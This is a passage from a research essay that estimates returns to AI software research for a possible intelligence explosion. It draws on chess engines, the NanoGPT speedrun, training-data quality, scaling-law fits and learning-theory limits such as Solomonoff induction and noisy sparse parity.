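Stockfish gained a total of 521 points from version 8 to version 18 in the fastest games and about 350 in the slower ones. Extra computation, or any improvement that acts like it, helps an engine more when the engine has little computation to begin with. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500, lowered it by 335. Doubling the engine's speed could therefore have gained 14 points or 335, depending on the computer.

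New software may also be better mainly because it suits bigger machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two tests to measure this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The first would measure how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on its original hardware. The second would measure how much computation the old engine needs to keep up with the new one running on modern hardware. With Christiano's illustrative numbers, the new engine might need 1% of the old computer's power, a gain of two OOMs, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's power, a gain of four OOMs. The first test measures progress towards a floor, and the second measures progress towards a ceiling. Savings in language models also vary with the scale of the test.

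Only parts of this experiment have been done. The 32-fold result for Stockfish 3 is of the second kind. For the first kind, hippke found that Stockfish 8 could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a home computer from 1997. Home programs reached that level only in about 2006, on much faster machines. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke had put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude. The two results involve different engines and periods, so they cannot show how much of the progress was adaptation.

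### Draws and the apparent ceiling

Strong engines draw most of their games, which compresses the differences between their ratings. *Useful data*, a copy of a Stockfish wiki page, reports a test of endgame tables, which give an engine the correct result of any position with six pieces or fewer. The tables added about 20 Elo points in fast games, where 59% of games ended in draws, and about 11 points in longer games, where 71% did. The same information had about half the effect in longer games because the better player had fewer chances to turn its advantage into a win.

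The Elo formula shows how low the ceiling on engine ratings could be. If a perfect player drew 90% of its games against the best current engine and won the other 10%, it would score 55% of the points and be rated only 35 points higher. This would be true whether the current engine needed twice as much computation to play perfectly or a trillion times as much. A flat rating is therefore almost no guide to how many orders of magnitude of headroom remain in the computation.

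The measured gain also depends on the opponents. From version 3 to version 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in its developers' matches between versions, but 379 on a public list that includes many other engines. The developers still report steady gains in their matches, with up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19, which came out later in 2026. On the Computer Chess Index, the gain was at most 17 points from version 16 to 17, and 10 to 31 points from version 17 to 18.

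### Whether returns decline depends on the scale

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as its opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. Each doubling of strength adds about 120 Elo points. The improvement of 50 Elo points a year in Grace's data is linear and adds up to 2,000 points over four decades. On the basic measure, the same improvement is exponential growth of 33% a year, or 100,000-fold in total.

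Other measures have the same ambiguity. Grace found "steeply diminishing" progress in machine learning when measured by percentage accuracy. If a program improves from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the second gain is half the first in percentage points, but each step halves the number of errors. Grace says that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure.

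Stockfish's recent progress looks slower when measured by rating than by efficiency. On the Computer Chess Index, the engine gained 61 to 113 points between version 14, in July 2021, and version 17, in September 2024. That is 19 to 36 points a year, compared with an average of about 47 points a year on the public list between versions 3 and 13. But the Stockfish developers report that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. A sixfold gain in a little over three years is about 75% a year, up from 54% a year in the earlier period. The tests are too different to establish that efficiency improved faster than before, but they show no sign of the slowdown seen in the ratings.

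A claim that returns are declining therefore needs to justify its choice of scale. Grace suggests that for a process of self-improvement, the natural scale is the unit used to measure the inputs. In the simplest software-only feedback loop, the input is research labour, which grows in proportion to efficiency, so r counts doublings of efficiency. Using Elo points or exam marks instead would change the result.

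Some conclusions about growth in capability don't depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord proves that if a measure of capability would reach infinity in a finite time, so would its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which of the two a modeller uses. Efficiency can't serve as a common scale for old and new software when no amount of computation lets the old match the new. A commenter on Christiano's post says this has happened in Go, where the neural engine KataGo, running on a single processor core with almost no search, plays at a level that older engines cannot reach even on large clusters.

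### How well the comparison carries over to AI

The solver results suggest that r can stay above 1 in an old field. By definition, r is above 1 when efficiency grows by a larger factor than cumulative research effort. Mixed-integer programming software became 50 times faster in the two decades after 2001. If yearly research effort had been constant from 1951 to 2001, it would have had to average more than 120 times that level over the next two decades for r to be only 1. Nobody has measured the actual effort, but such a large increase seems very unlikely. For chess, whether r is above 1 depends on the date from which effort is counted. Cumulative effort since the 1950s cannot plausibly have grown 32-fold between 2013 and 2021, but cumulative effort on Stockfish alone, which began in 2008, might have.

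These estimates probably overstate the returns to research in a loop that would have to run on fixed hardware, because some of the apparent returns come from greater computing power. Faster computers let researchers try methods that had been unworkable, as Bixby reports of the machines of the 1970s, and test each change more quickly. Stockfish's developers, for example, rely on volunteers who lend them processor time for test games.

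Christiano argues that the comparison is still informative. If doubling the research doubled performance in several unrelated fields, that would be some evidence for the same pattern in neural networks, and if such returns were rare, that would be a reason for doubt. A critic replies in the comments that chess is unrepresentative, because its long, smooth record results from slow progress through many narrow tricks, whereas other problems went from impossible to easy within a few years. Neural evaluation partly supports the critic, since the largest recent jump in chess came from a general method developed outside it. It also suggests that a mature field can still have large gains left.

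The smoothness of solver progress is also a weak guide. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the smoothness partly to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty, and notes that the person who ran one of the main benchmarks headed a solver company and had an incentive to show large gains. Solvers and chess engines have mostly improved by between 10% and 150% a year, while recent estimates for AI software are several-fold a year. A young field with fast-growing investment could sustain that pace for a while and still slow to the pace of a mature one.

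When progress slows, it is hard to tell whether ideas have run out or people are putting in less effort. The algorithms in commercial mixed-integer solvers hardly changed between the 1970s and the late 1990s. Bixby blames this on the success of the early programs, which were good enough to dominate the market while three decades of relevant theory went almost unused. In 1998 the CPLEX team set out to build in as much of that theory as it could, and the new version was more than ten times faster than the previous one. The standstill in linear programming after 2004 could have a similar cause, since few people work hard on a problem that most of their customers consider solved. Effort in AI research has grown rapidly throughout the period for which we have measurements, so we can't tell from its record what happens when effort stops growing.

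## Retraining old models with new methods

Researchers measure past gains in training efficiency by finding how little computation newer methods need to match an old model's performance. Because the target stays fixed, the results track progress towards the minimum computation the task requires. They do not show how low that minimum is, but a long enough series of results can show whether each further saving is harder to find than the last.

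### AlexNet

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. OpenAI trained open-source versions of later networks to the same accuracy and measured how much computation each needed. Training AlexNet had taken about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 as much, a gain of 1.6 OOMs in seven years. OpenAI estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

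The intermediate results suggest a mild slowdown. By OpenAI's figures, efficiency doubled about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet in 2014, every 15 months from then to ShuffleNet in 2017, and every 21 months from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet. Six networks are too few to establish a trend, and efficiency improved at very different rates on other tasks. In translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less computation to outperform a three-year-old system. The 44-fold figure covers only each network's final training run, not the experiments that led to its design.

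### GPT-2

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss had fallen 700-fold by 2026, which is 2.8 OOMs, or a halving every nine months. Parker Whitfill, a co-author, had arrived at almost the same number by assuming identical hardware throughout. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites Whitfill's estimate alongside a much lower one by Hans Gundlach, who found that the cost fell about 75-fold.

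New methods save time by needing fewer operations and by getting more operations per second out of the same chip. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Whitfill's total then implies a gain of about twentyfold in operations per second, while Gundlach's implies only two- or threefold. Gains in speed come from methods such as using less precise numbers and FlashAttention, which spends less time moving data around the chip. These gains are limited because no program can run a chip faster than its peak speed. Gundlach's figure is also uncertain. He warns in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that some of his inputs, such as how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

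In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported (quoted in Willison, 2026) that he could beat the largest GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. This 600-fold reduction differs from the 700-fold figure because it measures dollars and test scores rather than time and pretraining loss, and it includes cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), guesses that hardware contributed a factor of six, while Gundlach estimates about ten. Software would then account for a factor of 60 to 100, close to Gundlach's 75.

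### The speed contest

Since May 2024, programmers have competed in the "NanoGPT speedrun" to retrain the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. The rules in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* require them to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed collection of web text.

| Date | Record time | Average time per halving since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | |
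| January 2025 | about 3 min | 2 months |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | (almost no progress) |
| October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 9 months |
| March 2026 | 86 s | 7 months |
| June 2026 | 77 s | about 20 months |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times for 2025, and Wang (2026) gives the June 2026 record. The record time halved nearly four times in less than eight months, but the next halving took more than a year. The slowdown was uneven, though. The record halved again within a year after the first half of 2025, when the trend had suggested that progress was over.

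METR examined what had changed across the first 77 records. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text), which the developers of two large Chinese models later adopted. The twelfth cut the time by 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to others. Other records added connections that skip layers, used 8-bit numbers in the output layer, or adjusted a single setting. The rules fix the text, so none of the savings came from better data. Gundlach estimates that nearly all the savings came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running them faster, because the starting program was already well optimised.

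New records now improve on the previous one by much less. The first 20 cut the training time by an average of 13% each, and the next 58 by just over 1%. In May 2026, a team of Yale students cut the time by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, as one of them describes in the blog post *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

Smaller steps need not mean lower returns if each step also takes less work. In a July study, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, an estimate METR regards as highly uncertain. METR found no clear rise in that figure since January 2025, which it calls somewhat surprising. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

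If every halving took the same effort, r would equal the number of halvings so far, because doubling the total effort would produce that many again. There have been about five in the contest, so r would be about 5. But this counts only the contestants' own effort, and most of their gains came from ideas developed elsewhere. Of the 31-fold speedup to March 2026, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported unchanged from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. The total effort should also include the work behind the imported ideas, which nobody has counted.

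Returns have fallen more sharply for AI systems than for people. METR ran several AI agents on the March 2026 record with budgets of thousands of dollars. The best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements cheaply, then levelled off at a point human contributors could have reached for about $3,000 or less. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 training runs in a version of the contest that mainly allows changes to the optimiser. They cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. These tests started agents from work that many people had already improved, and did not cover people and agents working together. A company using AI to improve AI set the June record, which was 3% faster than the previous one.

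### Why a small target may reach its floor first

Each recorded time includes starting the program and loading data, which Gundlach expects to matter more as the times get shorter. If these steps took a hypothetical 15 of the 77 seconds, even a method that needed no computation would be only about five times faster. Chip speed sets a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program running at half a chip's peak speed can improve by at most a factor of two.

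The loss target of 3.28 leaves some room for further gains because it is well above the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however large the model and its data. A second track of the contest, with a model nearly three times as large, reaches a loss of 2.92. But the rules cap the model's size and fix its data, ruling out two changes that a developer without these rules would try. Gundlach thinks it entirely possible that training efficiency could improve by several more OOMs before levelling off, particularly with larger design changes, but gives no calculation.

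Some improvements are also nearly undetectable at this scale. Eight H100s can do at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP in 77 seconds, a hundred-millionth of what the largest training runs use. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text, and it put too little of the budget into text. The mistake made little difference at the scale of their experiments, so a contest to train a small model quickly could hardly have exposed it, but the loss in performance grew with the budget. DeepMind corrected the mistake in 2022 with its Chinchilla sizing rule.

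Gundlach finds that the same changes from the contest help about equally at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. This is weak evidence against room for improvement in larger models, because contestants keep a change only if it helps a small model. Jordan has said that some of the tricks probably won't carry over to larger models.

### Savings that grow with scale

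*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain by measuring individual improvements. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gives 21.7-fold, but a direct comparison of the old and new models gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brought the total to 76-fold, more than two orders of magnitude below the original estimate.

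The researchers then extrapolated the trends from their LSTM and Transformer experiments to larger compute budgets. The gain from switching to Transformers grew from about 77-fold at 2017 budgets to more than 350-fold at 2023 budgets. At the larger scale, correcting the sizing rule multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7, and all the other changes together multiplied it by 2.6.

| Computation used | Estimated gain, 2012–2023 | In OOMs | Average gain per year |
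|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20× | 1.3 | 1.3× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 2.2 | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360× | 3.5 | 2.1× |

In the bottom row, the two changes that matter more at larger scales account for 88% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. At the smallest scale, software improved less over the decade than hardware would have by doubling every two years.

The bottom row is also the least certain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates a trend over more than five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so more tuning might shrink the gap. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that the dependence on scale could change at larger scales.

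If this holds, a measured rate of progress may reflect the choice of baseline more than researchers' inventiveness. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word, and then trains larger versions every year with no further changes. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but against an ordinary Transformer it doubles once and then stops improving.

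### What fixed hardware would change

In a software-only feedback loop, training compute would stop growing, so the part of measured progress that comes from using the same designs at larger scale would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the other, an extreme case, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. Raising A to 1,000 increases capability tenfold under the first formula but has no effect under the second until the developer gets more compute.

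They also offer a reason to doubt the pessimistic formula. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing budgets made such methods more useful. If budgets were fixed, people or AI systems would look for methods that make better use of them, as university laboratories do now. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since developers already have good reason to want them.

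A loop on fixed hardware would at least keep the gains already made. It would run on today's largest clusters, so a new design as good as the Transformer would give its full large-scale benefit at once. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one such design change in eleven years, so any average rests on a single event and is a poor basis for a forecast.

Separating new ideas from growing budgets could greatly change the estimate of r. For a period of steady growth, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency and effort each triple every year, r is 1. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected sizing rule, amount to about 30% a year, and the GPT-2 record suggests about 60%. If those were the only gains available on fixed hardware,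 r would be between 0.24 and 0.43. This range is probably too low, because it divides the gains from one kind of work by the effort that went into all kinds, including data and reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

### The role of better data

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, and they spend billions of dollars a year on this data. Millidge added that new algorithms, such as Muon, had recently begun to contribute more.

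To test the claim, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models from scratch on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

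Multiplying these two savings gives a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han combined both kinds of improvement, efficiency rose by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up. This can be true even if much of the computation they save overlaps.

The benefit of better text probably depends on the test as well. Models trained on one large collection, which included patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the 2019 text on questions that reward training on ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need far more text overall.

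Gundlach disputes how much of the gain is due to the quality of the text. Karpathy's reproductions matched GPT-2 on one common test after training on between a third and a tenth as much text. But GPT-2 probably trained on its small collection about ten times over, while the reproductions generally trained on new text throughout. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more text and using it properly. Gundlach suspects that better quality, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for a gain of between two and four times.

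Both explanations weaken a simple extrapolation of past progress. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains. A developer can likewise gain only once from no longer repeating a small collection. Some spending on data also pays experts to write new material. Measures of research effort that count only researchers and computing power omit this spending, so they overstate what the researchers achieved.

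Data that developers create for later stages of training may have a higher limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, unlike filtering, this work could expand with demand and that AI systems could do much of it. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that many past improvements in data came from trying a selection and seeing how a model performed, which automated researchers could also do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow a feedback loop but not stop it from accelerating. There is no measured rate of return for this work comparable to the AlexNet and GPT-2 records, because developers publish little about how they make their data or what it costs.

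## What learning theory allows

Experiments with old models measure how much data and computation researchers have saved so far. Researchers use learning theory to study how much any learner could save, including learners that nobody has built. The theory gives a firm lower limit on prediction error and several limits on the data a learner needs. None of these limits yet shows how many orders of magnitude more efficient AI software can become, because each depends on quantities nobody can measure or leaves out the amount of computation needed.

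### The scaling formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers and fitted one formula to their losses:

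L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The other letters are constants estimated from the data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and got a noticeably different fit. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. The last two rows of the table apply each fit to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their sizing rule. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

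| | Original fit | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss above E | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but under the original fit, better learners could remove almost one and a half times as much of that loss.

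No learner can get below E, for the same reason nobody can predict a fair coin. A predictor that gives heads a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.693. If it gives heads 60%, it does better on heads but worse on tails, and its average loss rises to 0.714. For any source of data, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the one whose probabilities match the true ones. That lowest loss is the entropy of the source. Text has entropy because the words so far seldom determine the next one.

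The value of E is less certain than its existence. It depends on how much earlier text the model can use. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many kinds of text, the next character keeps getting more predictable as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. The fitted value also has a standard error of 0.03 in the re-analysis, about a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and E. It is an extrapolation too, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it.

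### What better constants and exponents would save

A better learner could have a smaller A or B, or a larger a or b. According to the re-analysis, limited data adds 2,085.4 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.366, or about 0.075, to Chinchilla's loss. If a new method halved B, the developer could reach the same loss with 6.7 times less data (2^(1/0.366)) at any scale. If it raised b instead, that factor would grow with the amount of data.

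| Change | Data saved at 1.4 trillion tokens | Data saved at 1.4 quadrillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B falls by 10% | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| B halves | 6.7× | 6.7× |
| b rises from 0.366 to 0.5 | 7× | 45× |

The last row assumes that the old and new learners perform equally well at one billion tokens. Raising b in the formula while leaving B unchanged would instead give a saving of about 1,800-fold at Chinchilla's scale, but only because the learners would then be equal after a single token.

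The savings in computation can be larger. If a developer divides the computing budget optimally between model size and data, the loss above E is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power ab/(a + b), which is 0.178 in the re-analysis. Halving both A and B would then reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 49, or 1.7 OOMs. The formula does not give a minimum for either constant, so it does not show how many such halvings are possible.

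A developer could save only a limited amount of data through size alone. An infinitely large model of the same type would lose the A/Nᵃ term and could match Chinchilla with about 190 billion tokens, 7.4 times fewer than Chinchilla used. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested a similar idea by fixing the data at 200 million tokens and letting computation grow. Models trained with standard methods soon began to memorise the text and did worse on new text. The team prevented this with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited computation this would match the standard method on 5.17 times as much data. The best result they measured, with five models, was a 3.75-fold saving.

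The exponents and the irreducible loss hardly differed between the methods, so nearly all the gain came from a constant that was about a third lower. This saves data by using more computation, so it would improve training efficiency only if the developer were limited by a shortage of text.

### Whether the exponents can change

Researchers disagree about whether a new learner could have better exponents. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of today's models fix the exponents at one third for size and data, and one sixth for computation. One such feature is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If they are right, progress with these models must come from the constants, and a 10% cut in the loss above E would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.9.

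Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derive the data exponent from the text instead, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Words that are far apart are weakly related, and a learner needs a lot of data to tell a weak relation from chance. More data therefore lets it use longer stretches of context. The researchers measured how quickly these relations fade with distance and how much each extra token of context helps. From these two measurements they predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and small Transformers matched both predictions.

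The text may not impose this limit on every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that in a simplified artificial language, a different kind of network does better than their theory allows. They suggest that undiscovered learners with larger exponents may exist for real text too. Their theory also conflicts with Liu and Gore's, in which the exponent hardly depends on the text.

Some experiments have changed an exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, made models deeper partway through training. This cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵. The saving grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in computation. In a much simpler model of learning, Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural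 Scaling Laws*, raised the size exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimiser, but they leave open whether this carries over to large language models. If hardware is fixed, the computing budget is too, so even a better exponent would provide only the saving at that budget.

### How much data is enough

The standard results on sample size start with a learner that must choose among M candidate rules, one of which is perfect. The learner discards every rule that gets an example wrong. A rule that errs 1% of the time survives m examples with probability 0.99ᵐ, so with a million rules, about 1,830 examples leave at most a 1% chance that any rule with an error rate of 1% or more survives. With a billion rules, the learner needs only about 2,520. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of M and is inversely proportional to the error rate allowed.

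If no rule is perfect, the learner has to compare measured error rates, which vary by chance. About 380,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure of choosing a rule whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best among a million rules. Halving that gap takes four times as many examples, so the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the same rate, an exponent of ½, as the known limit for the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, and note that their own data exponent was far below it. Some problems have structure that allows faster rates.

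These bounds are very conservative because they guarantee success whatever the data look like. If each of Chinchilla's parameters takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power 1.1 trillion possible versions of the model. Assuming one of those versions is perfect, the bound guarantees a 1% error rate after about 78 trillion examples, 55 times the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on. That many examples would be enough even in the worst case, but the bound doesn't show how few would be enough with real text.

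The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible set of answers. Suppose there are eight inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen five of them. The other three can have eight combinations of answers. If all eight are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time on average. The same holds for larger problems. The theorems are sometimes taken to mean that no learner can be better than another, but they assume that every combination of answers is equally likely.

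The theorems assume a world without patterns, so they don't rule out large differences between learners on text, images or scientific data, which are full of patterns. They also show that a learner can be efficient with data only if its built-in assumptions suit the data. People become fluent after far fewer words than language models are trained on, which suggests that better assumptions than today's are possible.

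### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes only that some computer program, which may use random numbers, generates the data. The predictor gives every possible program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it. The predictor's output is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

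To prove the guarantee, let K be the length of the shortest program that describes the true source. Solomonoff's predictor includes this program in its average with a weight of about 2^(−K), so it always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives them. Each halving of the probability adds one bit of loss, so over a sequence of any length the predictor loses at most about K bits more than someone who knew the source from the start.

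*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result as a limit on errors. If the source involves no chance, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong answers add up to at most 0.69 × K. The predictor would therefore make fewer than 700,000 expected mistakes on a sequence that a million-bit program can generate, even if the sequence never ended. For random sources, the total expected squared error has the same limit, apart from a constant.

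Because the total excess loss is bounded, the average falls at least as fast as 1/D, an exponent of 1 compared with Chinchilla's 0.366. The amount of data this would save depends entirely on K. Chinchilla's shortage of data adds about 0.11 bits per token to its loss. The table gives the number of tokens after which Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to have an average excess loss no larger than this.

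| Assumed K for human text | Tokens needed | Guaranteed saving compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) | 0.9 billion | 3.2 OOMs |
| 10¹⁰ bits (1.25 gigabytes) | 92 billion | 1.2 OOMs |
| 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) | 9.2 trillion | None |

Nobody knows K for human text. It would have to cover the regularities of language and whatever facts about the world help to predict what people write. No algorithm can calculate K in general. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, it is impossible to prove that a particular piece of data needs a program longer than some fixed limit, often only a few thousand bits. Frontier models hold terabytes, so no proof can rule out a far smaller program that does the same job, though this is not evidence that one exists.

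Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor either. Weighing a program requires knowing what it will output. A program that has produced nothing so far may be about to finish or may run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. A computer could approach the right weights by running more programs for longer, but nobody could ever tell how close it was.

*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) names Leonid Levin's universal search as the optimal way to approximate the predictor. Levin's method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time. If that program would find the answer in t steps, the search finds it in about 2^l × t steps, plus the time to check answers. In theory this is as fast as the best possible program apart from the constant factor 2^l, but that factor is about 10³⁰ for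 a program of only 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters.

Universal search is thus an extreme case of a galactic algorithm. Knowledge reduces the penalty very quickly, since knowing ten more bits of the program in advance reduces the search time by three OOMs. The amount of time an ideal but practical learner could save depends on how much of this search human researchers or AI systems can avoid.

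### Enough data but too little computation

A learner can have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches, of which only 10 matter. It displays "odd" if an odd number of those 10 are on, and "even" otherwise, but 5% of the time it displays the wrong word. The learner sees random settings of the switches and the word displayed for each, and has to find the 10 that matter. Computer scientists call this problem noisy sparse parity.

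There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 switches out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits of information. Because of the errors, each example supplies at most 0.71 bits, so the learner needs at least about 110 examples. With 150, the right set will almost always fit the data better than any other.

Finding that set is much harder. A set with nine of the ten right switches fits no better than a random one, so the learner gets no sign that it is close. Testing every set on 150 examples would take about 4 × 10²⁵ checks, comparable to the number of FLOP in the largest AI training runs. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) gives a faster method, whose running time depends mainly on the number of ways to choose half as many switches. Here that means choosing five, which can be done in about 8 trillion ways. Errors in the examples can raise the running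 time considerably. If 30 switches matter instead of 10, the learner needs about 270 examples rather than 110, but the number of ways to choose half of them, now 15, rises by 20 OOMs.

Researchers widely believe that no method can avoid this growth, as *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports, but they have proved it only for restricted kinds of learner. One kind uses only averages over many examples, much as neural networks normally do in training. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a proof that the number of averages such a learner needs grows as nᵏ, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter.

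The same restriction can make such a bound misleading. If the machine never makes errors, a learner can treat each example as an equation and solve the equations by the elimination method taught in school, using about 1,000 examples and at most a billion or so steps. The nᵏ bound still holds for learners restricted to averages, but it doesn't apply to elimination, which uses individual examples. Similarly, the bound on comparisons doesn't apply to counting sort.

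Limited memory can also make a learner need more data. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes a theorem by Ran Raz about the error-free version in which any number of the switches may matter. With 1,000 switches, a learner with less than 40,000 bits (five kilobytes) of memory needs at least a trillion examples. With enough memory, about a thousand examples suffice.

The amount of data a learner could save can therefore be very different from the amount of computation it could save. If important patterns in text or scientific data resemble noisy parity, a learner could save data only by using vastly more computation. Nobody has measured how common such patterns are. Today's models learn a great deal from text with simple step-by-step training, so many useful patterns must be easier to learn than noisy parity.

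### What a learner with limited computation can extract

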